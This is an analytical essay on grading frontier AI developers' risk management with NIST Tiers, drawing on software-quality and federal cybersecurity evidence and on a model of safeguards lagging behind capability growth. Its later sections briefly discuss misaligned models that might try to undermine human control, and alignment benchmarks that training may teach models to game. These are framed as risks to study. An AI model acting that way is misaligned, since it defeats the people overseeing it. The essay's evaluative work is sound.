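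Timing can separate some of the cases. Suppose a policy requires a developer to stop training once a model crosses a threshold. If a model crosses it on Monday, training continues, and the board raises the threshold on Wednesday, a grader should record a breach even if every step was properly approved. If the board had raised the threshold a year earlier, there would have been no breach. Anthropic's change falls between these examples. By its own account, no model had triggered a pause. But on 10 February, two weeks before the new version, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automated research.

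Anthropic's log of revisions shows that the company has both tightened and loosened its rules. This matters because a review process that only loosened them would be suspicious.

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months, not every three | A new threshold for models that speed up AI research |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None |
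| 3.0, February 2026 | No unconditional promise to pause | Regular Risk Reports and public safety goals |
| 3.2, April 2026 | None | The trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Complete Risk Reports go to at least 200 staff, not to all staff with regular clearance | The company must disclose when it has removed material from the public version |

The additions mostly concern reporting and oversight. Better reporting makes a bad decision easier to spot but doesn't prevent it, and the largest removal concerns what the company must do when the risk is too high.

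A workable rule would treat an approved weakening as neutral for Tier 3 if the company followed its own procedure and the old rule had not yet required it to act. The company should get no credit towards Tier 4 unless it can show that residual risk will stay within its previously stated limit. The grader should also publish the old and new promises beside the grade. Otherwise companies can make Tier 3 easier to reach by promising less. For example, a developer that makes three undemanding promises and keeps them all has followed its policy, whereas one that keeps nine out of ten promises has not.

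This rule leaves Anthropic's governance grade unchanged. A stricter reader who thinks the old promise was about to constrain the company would count the change as a breach and rule out Tier 3.

A promise is also an imperfect guide to what a company will do. Nine months after removing the commitment, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported. Its current policy explicitly allows this. But a published commitment is supposed to let outsiders rely on a pause in advance, and they could not have relied on this one.

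### Why the Tiers don't average

The Tiers form an ordinal scale, which means that the numbers give an order but not distances. Finishing places in a race are also ordinal. They show that one runner beat another, but not whether the gap was a second or a minute. Similarly, Tier 4 is above Tier 3 and Tier 3 is above Tier 2, but nothing in NIST's text implies that the two steps are the same size.

This matters as soon as someone takes an average. Suppose a grader gives two invented developers a Tier for each of the CSF's six Functions:

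| Function | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 4 | 3 |
| Identify | 4 | 3 |
| Protect | 4 | 3 |
| Detect | 1 | 3 |
| Respond | 1 | 2 |
| Recover | 1 | 2 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 2.67 |

B has the higher mean. Relabeling the four Tiers 1, 2, 4 and 8 keeps their order and adds no information about either company. But A's mean becomes (3 × 8 + 3 × 1) ÷ 6 = 4.5 and B's becomes (4 × 4 + 2 × 2) ÷ 6 = 3.33, which puts A well ahead.

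To see what decides the result, call the sizes of the three steps between Tiers *a* (from 1 to 2), *b* (from 2 to 3) and *c* (from 3 to 4). A has the higher mean whenever

3*c* > 3*a* + *b*.

With equal steps this is 3 > 4, which is false, so B leads. If the first two steps are equal, A leads when the top step is more than a third larger than either of them. Nobody knows the real sizes of the steps. The first might be the largest, because a company that starts testing its models at all may prevent more harm than one that adds forecasts to an already good process. In that case B should lead comfortably. Anyone who ranks the two developers by their means is assuming that the steps are equal, usually without noticing.

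Some comparisons don't depend on the labels. A grader can count how many Functions reach each Tier:

| Functions at | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 2 or higher | 3 | 6 |
| Tier 3 or higher | 3 | 4 |
| Tier 4 | 3 | 0 |

If one developer led or tied in every row, its mean would be at least as high as the other's under any numbering that kept the tiers in order. Here B leads in two rows and A in one, so the grades alone don't determine which is better.

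Renumbering the Tiers doesn't change the minimum either. A's lowest grade is still Tier 1 and B's is still Tier 2. Taking the minimum makes sense when one weak part can make the strong ones ineffective. Developer A, for example, has excellent defences but would probably not notice an intruder who got past them. Naik and colleagues cite the ML Test Score as a precedent. This checklist for machine-learning systems takes the lowest of four section scores so that engineers can't neglect any section.

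Using the lowest Tier as the overall grade discards a lot of information, though. A developer with five Functions at Tier 4 and one at Tier 1 gets the same grade as a developer with all six at Tier 1. The weak Function also may not matter much. If the main danger is theft of the model weights, a poor grade for Recover is less worrying than a poor grade for Protect, because nobody can reliably get stolen weights back.

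The minimum is also sensitive to mistakes. Suppose a developer is really at Tier 3 in all six Functions, and the grader has a 10% chance of placing each one a Tier too low, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such mistake is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47,

so the developer would get an overall Tier 2 almost half the time. Splitting the grade into more parts makes this worse.

The alternative is to publish the grades separately. A security team can see from the first table that Developer A needs to work on detection, which they couldn't learn from 2.5 or "Tier 1" alone. But separate grades don't always produce a ranking, and readers who want one may calculate the mean themselves. A publisher can make this less likely by using the Tiers' names instead of their numbers, and by giving the minimum to anyone who insists on a single grade.

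Each trial grade is the lower of the two columns, which puts both Anthropic and OpenAI at Tier 2 or 3. Anthropic scores higher on the other scorecards, but public evidence isn't enough to separate the two companies on this scale. Zhipu's range covers all four Tiers, so it overlaps with both.

### The nearest precedent

Dotan and colleagues have already turned NIST's Tiers into part of a score for AI developers. Their maturity model uses the recommendations in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and borrows the Tiers from NIST's work on cybersecurity and privacy. It consists of 60 statements grouped into nine topics, such as "We measure our potential negative impacts". A grader can score each statement or only the nine topics, using three metrics:

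- Coverage: how many of NIST's recommended activities the company carries out.
- Robustness: how rigorously it does so. This is where the Tiers come in. Dotan and colleagues draw six ideals from them: the activities should be regular, systematic, adaptive, well resourced, done by trained people, and connected to the rest of the business.
- Input diversity: how far the company uses the views of different people inside and outside it.

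The grader rates each metric low (one point), medium (two points) or high (three points). The total determines a score from 1 to 5.

| Total points | Score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 |

Dotan and colleagues grade Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app and an English test, as an example. They considered only the topic on measuring risk and only one document, the company's 18-page standards for responsible AI in the test. The document covered most of the risks NIST lists, including fairness, privacy and security, so coverage was high (3 points). It set out goals and recommended activities in detail but didn't show that staff carried them out, so robustness was medium (2 points). It required staff to document effects on people such as test takers but not to consult those people, so input diversity was low (1 point). The total is 6 points, which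 gives a score of 3.

They gave OpenAI a score of 1 for the same topic, rating it low on every metric. Their evidence was a 1,200-word statement on safety from April 2023. They also looked at the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published that December, and thought it suggested plans for high robustness, though only for catastrophic risks. So a grader could rate the same company low or high for robustness in the same year, depending on which document and which risks they chose.

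The points have the same problem as averaged Tiers. A company with high coverage, high input diversity and low robustness gets seven points and a score of 3, and so does a company with one high rating and two medium ones. Treating them as equal assumes that moving from low to medium is worth as much as moving from medium to high, and that a step in coverage can make up for a step in robustness. The first company might consult widely on every risk and then handle each one haphazardly, which fits the description of Tier 1, but a reader who saw only the score of 3 wouldn't know that. The model then averages these scores to get one for each of the framework's four functions.

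Dotan and colleagues say that scoring involves a great deal of personal judgment, and they don't claim to produce objective scores. They expect graders using the current guidelines to vary widely in what they accept as evidence and in how they rate the same evidence. They therefore ask graders to give their evidence and reasoning with every score, so that others can dispute specific points.

The trial by Naik and colleagues suggests that grades vary more when the evidence changes than when the same evidence is judged again. Language models that judged the same evidence about an agent a second time gave the same level in 27 of 30 cases, compared with only 11 of 22 when the evidence changed. The judges all came from one family of models and graded software, not companies, so human graders may disagree more often. Still, two people grading OpenAI should probably agree on a list of documents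 before they discuss its Tier.

Dotan and colleagues also warn about ethics washing, in which a company uses the appearance of responsible practice to cover for poor practice. Their model scores processes, not results, so a company could score well even if its products did a lot of harm. They suggest looking for a high score in Govern and low scores in the other three functions, a pattern that the average of all four would hide. It may mean that the company writes policies but doesn't carry them out.

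They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target, and accept that it applies to their own model. They think there is less pressure to game the model because it is voluntary. That defence would be weaker if outsiders published a company's Tier without asking it, because the company could lose customers over a low grade.

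## Whether more rigorous process goes with fewer failures

A Tier grade helps outsiders only if companies with more rigorous processes have fewer or milder failures. Nobody has graded frontier developers for long enough to find out. Software companies and US federal agencies have much longer records, which allow some comparison between grades and failures.

### Defects in software

Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, studied 30 products from one large IT firm. Products built at higher levels of the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), the five-level scale for software companies, had higher quality. The more rigorous process took extra effort, but the firm saved more effort by having fewer defects to fix.

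*The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998), an earlier version of the study, describes the design in more detail. The firm wrote 3.5 million lines of code for one planning system between 1984 and 1996, improving its processes as it went. The researchers measured quality by the defects that the firm and its customer found in testing, and adjusted for each product's size and complexity. Each round of improvement raised quality by less than the one before, so much of the benefit may have come from the earliest rounds.

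A drop in defects is less reassuring if only the trivial ones disappeared. *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, 2011) examined 7,545 defects in an inventory system that one firm developed over twenty years, during which the firm rose from level 1 to level 5. A defect counted as severe if it made the program crash or fail at an important function. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter estimated that each additional level was associated with a lower chance that a defect was severe, by about 3 percentage points for defects found during development and about 14 points for those found after the customer had accepted the software.

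The benefit during development depended heavily on the project. The table gives the estimated share of development defects that were severe.

| Type of project | At level 1 | At level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| More complex | 66% | 45% |
| Less complex | 61% | 60% |
| Large | 69% | 44% |
| Clear requirements | 64% | 47% |

When the customer's requirements were vague, the level made little difference to this share.

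Harter and colleagues also cite a less encouraging case, Hewlett-Packard, which set out to cut its defects tenfold. After nine years it had cut defects relative to the amount of code sixfold, but critical and serious defects only 2.5-fold, which suggests the dangerous defects were harder to remove.

The 2011 study has several strengths. Outside teams assessed the firm's level, and both the firm and its customer checked each defect's severity. Following one firm also avoids comparing companies with different managers and hiring policies. But the firm's level mostly rose over time, so better tools or growing familiarity with the system could explain part of the improvement. The researchers checked team experience and staff turnover, among other things, and found no significant effect. The 7,545 defects came from several dozen projects, and those in the same project shared much the same level,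 so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would. The firm may also be unusual.

Studies of more companies have weaker comparisons. Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects in four organisations, all at level 5, so they couldn't compare them with projects at lower levels. Carnegie Mellon University (2004) tallied 23 cases of organisations using the CMM's successor, and seven of them had measured improvements in quality. Organisations with disappointing results presumably had less reason to report them.

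### Bach's critique

In *The Immaturity of CMM*, Bach (1994), a process specialist at the software company Borland, criticized the model. He thought its success stories might show only that people do better when they work together on something. Settling the question would require comparing the CMM with other approaches under controlled conditions. Microsoft, Apple and Borland were thriving, although he thought they would probably have been at level 1. IBM reportedly scored high but still badly mishandled a large project for the Federal Aviation Administration.

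The later studies answer part of this. When Bach republished the essay in 2019, he wrote that "not a shred of actual evidence" had been advanced for the CMM, a claim that was too strong by then. But the studies by Harter and colleagues didn't compare the CMM with another way of improving, so they can't show that its particular levels matter. The thriving level 1 companies are weaker evidence, because a company can sell a lot of software despite its defects.

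Bill Curtis, who had worked on the CMM, replied to Bach in *A Mature View of the CMM* that IBM officials blamed the project's problems on circumventing many of the company's standard processes to meet an unrealistic schedule. This defends the processes but not the rating, which evidently hadn't shown what IBM would do under pressure. A frontier developer's grade could have the same flaw, since the developer may be racing a competitor to release a model.

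Bach also complained of "level envy", in which companies pursue a higher level for its own sake. Curtis conceded that this happened, and wrote that when everyone wants the next level, staff give canned answers and the assessment no longer reveals the problems that need fixing. The CMM's developers therefore taught evaluators of companies bidding for government contracts to compare each bidder's strengths and weaknesses instead of scoring its level.

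### Ratings and incidents at federal agencies

The US government's evaluation of its own agencies is the closest thing to a long trial of Tier grades. Under a law called FISMA, an agency's inspector general or an outside auditor evaluates its information security every year. They rate each of the CSF's Functions on a five-level scale, from Ad Hoc to Optimized. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) regards Level 4, Managed and Measurable, as effective.

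*Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report, Fiscal Years 2020–2023* (2024), from the inspectors general's council (CIGIE), reviews four years of ratings. Inspectors rated about 60% of agencies' programmes effective each year, although the average for every Function was below Level 4. They can rate a programme effective at a lower level if they justify the rating based on the agency's mission and risks.

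Readers can use OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2024) to compare ratings with incidents.

| Fiscal year 2023 | 24 large agencies | About 60 smaller agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes rated effective | 8 | 43 |
| Incidents reported | 31,473 | 738 |

The smaller agencies were rated effective far more often and reported only 2% of the incidents, which appears to support the ratings. But the large agencies include the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which have far more staff and systems to attack. CIGIE also suspects that large agencies find it harder to run one programme across many divisions. Size could therefore lower an agency's rating and raise its incident count, even if the rating had no connection with how well the agency resists attacks.

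Following the agencies over time avoids some of this problem. Eight large agencies were effective in both 2022 and 2023, up from five in 2021. Yet total reported incidents rose 9.9% in 2023, to 32,211. According to OMB, agencies mainly attributed the rise to better detection, more automation and training, and changes in how they tracked incidents. About 99% of the incidents were categorized as unsubstantiated or inconsequential events, and OMB warned that the data couldn't show whether risk had gone up or down.

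The agencies' explanation is plausible but not certain. Inspectors' average rating for detecting and analysing incidents fell by 6% between 2021 and 2023, and medium-priority incidents rose from 1 to 31 in 2023. A single flaw in widely used software can hit many agencies at once, so the rise in incidents may not mean that their defences got worse.

### The major incidents

Serious breaches would be a better test than the total count, but there are few of them. Agencies reported 11 major incidents in fiscal year 2023. HHS had two, both at contractors. One was a ransomware attack that exposed data on more than 2.8 million people, and the other may have exposed data on 1.88 million. The HHS inspector general reports that auditors rated the department's programme "Not Effective" in 2025 for the sixth consecutive year, so it already had that rating when these breaches happened.

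One badly rated agency with serious breaches fits the idea that the ratings predict failures, but doesn't establish it. Even a full comparison for 2023 would say little. Seven of the 24 large agencies had at least one major incident. If the ratings were irrelevant, two or three of those seven should be among the eight effective agencies. There are 346,104 ways to choose seven agencies from 24, and 75,504 of them include at most one effective agency, so the chance of that happening by luck is

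75,504 ÷ 346,104 ≈ 0.22.

A fairly strong link between higher ratings and fewer failures could therefore easily be a coincidence. Several years of data would help, but the same agencies would appear repeatedly, and some would always be more attractive to attackers.

A major incident doesn't always mean that security failed badly. At the Treasury, a state-sponsored attacker had access to an employee's account for about 15 hours, but other layers of defence kept the attacker from reaching any information. An agency with poor monitoring might have missed the intrusion and so reported fewer incidents.

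Comparing the overall ratings with incidents is also partly circular. CIGIE says inspectors should consider the incidents an agency reported that year, so breaches can lower its rating. The council tested statistically whether ratings for individual Functions predicted the overall rating, but that test did not compare ratings with incidents.

Narrower ratings may be more useful. Agencies scored lowest on third-party security out of the 20 core measures that inspectors assess every year, and four of the 11 major incidents involved breaches of contractors' systems. This suggests that weak scores in an area may go with failures there, although contractors hold so much government data that some breaches would probably start with them whatever the agencies' scores.

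The latest results also show how much an agency's performance can vary by area. The Small Business Administration inspector general's *Fiscal Year 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA)* found that the agency had defined its policies but not carried them out consistently. FedScoop reported that the agency fell below the federal baseline in nine of ten areas but earned the top level for incident response. The Environmental Protection Agency reached Level 4 overall in its inspector general's *Audit of the EPA’s Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026), with Level 4 ratings on 19 of 25 measures and some remaining deficiencies.

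Agencies look much better in their own data than in inspectors' ratings. In 2023, the 23 large civilian agencies averaged 87 out of 100 on self-reported measures, and 12 scored at least 90, up from one the year before. Inspectors rated only a third of large agencies effective. The two systems measure different things, but the gap is a reason for caution when grading a frontier developer from what it publishes.

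GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024), from the US government's audit office, recommended improving the inspectors' measures. Agencies and inspectors general, who use the measures, told GAO that they should be linked more clearly to performance goals and take account of risk and an agency's size.

### How good security can look bad

A hypothetical example shows why incident counts are hard to interpret. Company A holds valuable secrets, so it invests heavily in security and attracts many attackers. Company B has little worth stealing and spends little on security.

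| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attacks per year | 100 | 10 |
| Share that succeed | 5% | 20% |
| Successful attacks | 5 | 2 |
| Share of those the company detects | 80% | 50% |
| Incidents reported | 4 | 1 |

Suppose company A reports four times as many incidents as company B, although an attack on A is only a quarter as likely to succeed. A researcher who compared the reports would conclude that security spending leads to more incidents. To correct for this, the researcher would need to know how many attacks each company faced and how many successful ones it failed to detect, and the companies may not know.

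This problem affects the software studies less because the customer tested each product according to a plan before accepting it, whether or not the developer was careful. An outside team could similarly test released AI models by spending the same number of hours trying to get around each model's safeguards, so a popular model wouldn't look worse just because more people attack it. This would measure the safeguards but not how much harm customers go on to do.

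### Whether the evidence carries over to frontier AI

Someone who wants to rely on Tiers could argue as follows:

1. More rigorous process reduced failures in software and cybersecurity.
2. It worked because organisations had many failures to learn from, the hazards stayed fairly similar, and they knew remedies that worked.
3. Frontier developers are in the same position.
4. So more rigorous process should reduce failures at frontier developers.

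The evidence for the first premise is decent for software, though much of it comes from very few firms. The premise is plausible for federal agencies, but the published ratings and incident counts don't establish it. The second premise is a reasonable explanation, but none of these studies tested it directly. The third is true of only some parts of a developer's work.

Developers have plenty of small failures to learn from. Users constantly look for ways around a model's safeguards, and a company can record each success and check whether its next filter stops it. Catastrophes are another matter. Suppose that six developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing one, and six more rigorous developers each have a 0.5% chance. The expected number is

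6 × 1% + 6 × 0.5% = 0.09 per year,

or about one catastrophe every 11 years. The rigorous group would be twice as safe, but nobody could tell this from the record for a very long time. A grader would have to use small failures as a substitute, and the software evidence is mixed on whether that works. In the 2011 study, severe defects became a smaller share of the total as the process improved, whereas at Hewlett-Packard they were slower to disappear.

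The hazards in ordinary security are fairly stable. OMB reports that, since 2017, weak passwords and similar flaws have been among the most common findings in assessments of agencies' most valuable systems. A developer protecting its model weights faces the same flaws, and its staff can learn from decades of other people's mistakes. Dangerous model abilities are much less stable, because each new model may be able to do something that the previous model's tests didn't cover.

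A rigorous process would also make an organization apply its best remedy everywhere and on time, which is worth less if that remedy is poor. One of the major federal incidents in 2023 began with a critical flaw that the Department of Transportation hadn't patched. The department rebuilt the affected servers with the latest patch, which it might have installed earlier under a more rigorous process. But when a new trick gets an AI model to help with a weapon, the developer may be able to block that trick without knowing how to prevent the next one.

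During development, process helped most when people knew what the software was supposed to do. An inventory system can be checked against the correct stock count, but there is no agreed specification for a frontier model that is safe enough to release. However, process also helped more on large and complex projects, which include training a frontier model. And for defects found after acceptance, Harter and colleagues found no significant sign that vague requirements weakened the benefit. Process could therefore still help AI developers, though the size of the benefit could be very different.

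A Tier is most likely to predict results where a developer's work resembles that of other organisations, such as protecting model weights and responding to incidents. It is less likely to predict whether the developer will recognise and control a dangerous ability that no earlier model had.

### Weak process as a warning

A defender of Tiers could still argue that a low grade is informative. A good process may miss a dangerous ability, but a company that never looks for one will probably miss it and have no reason to add safeguards. This argument depends on how the failure would happen, so it doesn't need decades of data.

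A low grade can also be much more informative than a high one. Suppose 20 developers have comparably dangerous models, and five of them have a weak process while 15 have a strong one. Four of the five and six of the 15 eventually have a serious failure, so the overall failure rate is 50%. Learning that a developer's process is weak raises the estimate to 80%, but learning that it is strong lowers it only to 40%. An outsider should then take a low grade seriously but not be very reassured by a high one.

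The software evidence gives this some support. If the earliest improvements bring the largest gains, the difference between Tier 1 and Tier 2 may matter more than the difference between Tier 3 and Tier 4. Incentives also support it, because companies have a reason to look more rigorous than they are and almost none to look less rigorous. A low grade based on actual evidence is therefore harder to dismiss as a show for the grader than a high one.

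Bach argued that skilled teams often have good informal processes, and that forcing a company to formalise them can produce an oversimplified official version while staff do the work another way. As with Zhipu, missing documents don't prove weak practice. Bach's objection is less persuasive for a company with hundreds of staff and several models in use at once, because the people who know an informal rule may not be there when someone needs it.

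A low grade is most urgent when the developer's models are capable enough for a missed test to be dangerous.

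## When capability grows faster than the controls

A filter that stops a weak model from helping with malware may do little against a model that can plan an entire attack. The developer doesn't have to become careless for this to happen. Its staff can hold the same reviews, run the same tests and install new safeguards on schedule, and its risk can still rise because the models have improved more than the safeguards have. The argument against relying on a Tier alone is as follows:

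1. A Tier describes how rigorously a developer manages risk.
2. The developer's residual risk depends on what its models can do relative to its controls.
3. Its models can become more capable while its process stays the same.
4. So two developers at the same Tier, or one developer at two different times, can have very different residual risks.

The second premise is true but incomplete, since it omits factors such as who uses the models and how the models tend to behave. The third is easier to dispute. A rigorous process is supposed to detect that a model has improved and produce stronger controls, so a defender of Tiers could argue that the controls will grow along with the capability. Whether they grow fast enough depends on how long the process takes.

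### A simple model

The numbers in this model are illustrative. Suppose that

- capability doubles every *d* months,
- the developer reviews its controls every *T* months,
- it needs *L* months after a review to build and install new controls, and
- it builds them to handle a model *m* times as capable as the one it has just reviewed.

If the developer holds a review at month 0, the new controls start working at month *L*. They have to last until the controls from the next review replace them, at month *T* + *L*. By then capability has grown by a factor of 2^((*T* + *L*)/*d*). The controls keep up only if that factor is no larger than *m*, which means

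*T* + *L* ≤ *d* × log₂(*m*).

A developer might review its controls every six months, need six months to build new ones, and allow a margin of 2. Since log₂(2) = 1, the 12 months from one review until the next set of controls is ready must be no longer than the time capability takes to double, so the controls are just sufficient if capability doubles every 12 months.

Now suppose capability doubles every six months. At month 0, the developer plans controls for models twice as capable as its current ones. It has such models at month 6, the day those controls start working. By month 12, when the next set of controls arrives, its models are four times as capable as at the start and twice as capable as the existing controls can handle. This repeats in every later cycle, so the developer's controls are almost always inadequate, even though it meets every deadline and follows the same process that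 sufficed before.

| Doubling time (months) | Longest *T* + *L* with a margin of 2 | Margin needed if *T* + *L* stays at 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 |

Halving the doubling time squares the margin the developer needs. A margin of 16 would mean building safeguards for a model 16 times as capable as any the developer has, with no such model to test them on. Ziosi and colleagues write in *Open Problems* that the pace of change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus, so the developer couldn't look up what would be adequate.

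More frequent reviews help only up to a point. NIST says work under Govern, Identify, Protect and Detect should be continuous, which would bring *T*, the time between reviews, close to zero. But a developer that needs six months to build a control would still fall behind if capability doubled every four months. A grader who checks how often a company reviews its safeguards should also ask how long its most recent ones took to build.

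### What the model leaves out

A single number can't describe real capability, because a new model may be far better at hacking but hardly better at biology. Its developer could then keep up in one area and fall behind in the other. Capability may also jump instead of doubling smoothly. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale".

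The model also assumes that controls work once they are in place. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the same document, reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. A developer can't count such a period as protected, even if the control was scheduled to be in place.

Other simplifications make the model too pessimistic. Controls that are slightly too weak don't guarantee a disaster, and hospitals and banks can improve their own defences in the meantime. AI could also help the developer build controls faster. Suppose four of the six months of building are engineering, which AI halves, and the other two are approvals and customer trials, which it can't shorten. Then *L* falls to four months and *T* + *L* to ten, which is still too slow if capability doubles every six months. The developer would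 have to speed up its reviews and approvals as well as its engineering.

### How fast capability doubles

The best-known doubling times come from METR, which rates a software task by how long a human expert would need to do it. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. *The perilous state of frontier AI*, an essay from August 2026, gives METR's doubling times as about seven months for 2019 to 2025, four months counting from 2024, and three months using only 2025 data. METR cautions that extrapolating from such short periods isn't reliable.

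Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months. With a margin of 2 and a review every six months, a doubling time of seven months would leave one month to build new controls, and a doubling time of four months would leave none. This calculation is rough because Anthropic also reviews models at other times, and a model that can handle tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

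The measurements are also becoming less precise. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but in March she called that forecast much too conservative. By then METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than 12 times the lower, a difference of over three and a half doublings. A developer with a margin of 2 couldn't tell from this estimate whether its controls were still adequate.

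In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR thought the model probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on the general trend and on information from Anthropic. The same month, according to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, METR tried and failed to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers that most need a large margin may therefore be least able to tell how much of it they have used.

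### Is a developer that falls behind still Adaptive?

Someone could object that the example can't occur at Tier 4. A developer whose controls lag behind its models isn't responding in the "timely and effective manner" that Tier 4 describes, so it was never at Tier 4. The example would then show a mistake in grading the developer, not a flaw in the scale.

The reply depends on how a grader reads "effective". One grader might ask only whether the developer tries to adapt, with forecasts, budgets and regular revisions. A developer could do all this and still be too slow, so developers at Tier 4 could have very different levels of risk, as the argument concludes. Another grader might require the controls to have kept up. Then, by definition, no developer at Tier 4 is falling behind, but the grader has to find out whether the controls are adequate before awarding the grade. Outsiders wanted the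 grade because they couldn't find that out for themselves.

As a middle course, the grader could check whether a developer's controls kept up over the past two years and, if they did, take that as a sign that they will keep up next year. This is reasonable when conditions are steady. But the process in the example worked when capability doubled every 12 months and failed when it doubled every six, so a good record at the slower pace would have been misleading.

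The objection also doesn't defend Tier 3, because that tier doesn't require a developer to adapt to the next model before it exists. In the trial grading, public evidence ruled out Tier 4 for the governance of Anthropic and OpenAI but left Tier 3 possible. So the developers that people most want to grade are in the part of the scale that the objection doesn't defend.

### When no control is good enough

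Some dangers may have no adequate control. In the model, *L* is then infinite, and no review schedule or margin can satisfy the condition. The developer can only keep capability from growing, by not training or not running the next model. A Tier 4 developer would presumably recognise this sooner than a Tier 2 developer, but it would face the same choice, and its Tier doesn't indicate what it would choose.

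Loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people can't stop them, may be a danger of this kind. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. A developer in this position doesn't know what *L* is. Cotra thinks companies should slow down voluntarily when necessary, but that durably reducing the risk will probably take shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally.

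Slowing down, which lengthens *d*, is less drastic than stopping. The developer in the example, whose capability doubles every six months, would need to stretch that to 12 months by spending about half its time not advancing. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning after the incidents of summer 2026. The example's developer needs six months of delay each year, and OpenAI's two-week pause would provide about a twelfth of that. The pause could still have been worthwhile if OpenAI used it to install a control it would otherwise have added much later.

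*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends dropping the company's unconditional promise to pause, on the grounds that the company needs flexibility. Flexibility has value, since a badly drawn threshold could force a company to halt work on a harmless model. But where no control exists, stopping is the only safeguard, and outsiders can't count on it if the policy leaves the decision open.

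### Low risk because the models were limited

METR's October 2026 review of part of Anthropic's August Risk Report comes close to a real example of this argument. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend, as low in July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

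If that is right, Anthropic's risk was low partly because its models were weak. A grader who saw the regular reports, the named officer and the outside review might have attributed the low risk to the process. As the models improve, the same process would have to control more risk.

Material that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The trial grades rest entirely on public evidence, so graders have reason to be cautious about them. Their assessment doesn't contradict Anthropic's range for management, because Tier 2 remains possible, but it makes the top of that range harder to believe.

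The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that METR later received. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed none.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be a real check on Anthropic because some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, it works from a building that also hosts some of them, it has too few people, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses the social ties and the shared building. These are good reasons to discount its reassurances, but weaker reasons to discount its criticisms, because a reviewer too friendly with a company would be more likely to leave criticisms out.

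ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic's own rating of the risk from misalignment had also risen, from "very low" in its February report to "low" in its August report, while the company went on publishing reports and arranging outside reviews. This fits the argument, since a rigorous process didn't stop the estimated risk from growing. But a developer can also raise its estimate because it has investigated more thoroughly, so the change doesn't show how much the actual risk grew.

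### A faster pace

In November, METR published a much deeper investigation of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

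The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

To see how much the disagreement matters, suppose the developer in the model had been just keeping up, with capability doubling every 12 months. The table assumes that each doubling of capability adds the same number of points to the index, which nobody has established.

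| Speed-up | New doubling time (months) | Margin needed if *T* + *L* stays at 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10.9 | 2.1 |
| 1.4 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.9 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 2.9 | 4.1 | 7.5 |

At the bottom of the range, a slightly larger margin would be enough, but at the top the developer would need controls for models more than seven times as capable as those it had just reviewed. A company that wants to be Adaptive has to plan for some figure in between, and underestimating the growth is worse than overestimating it.

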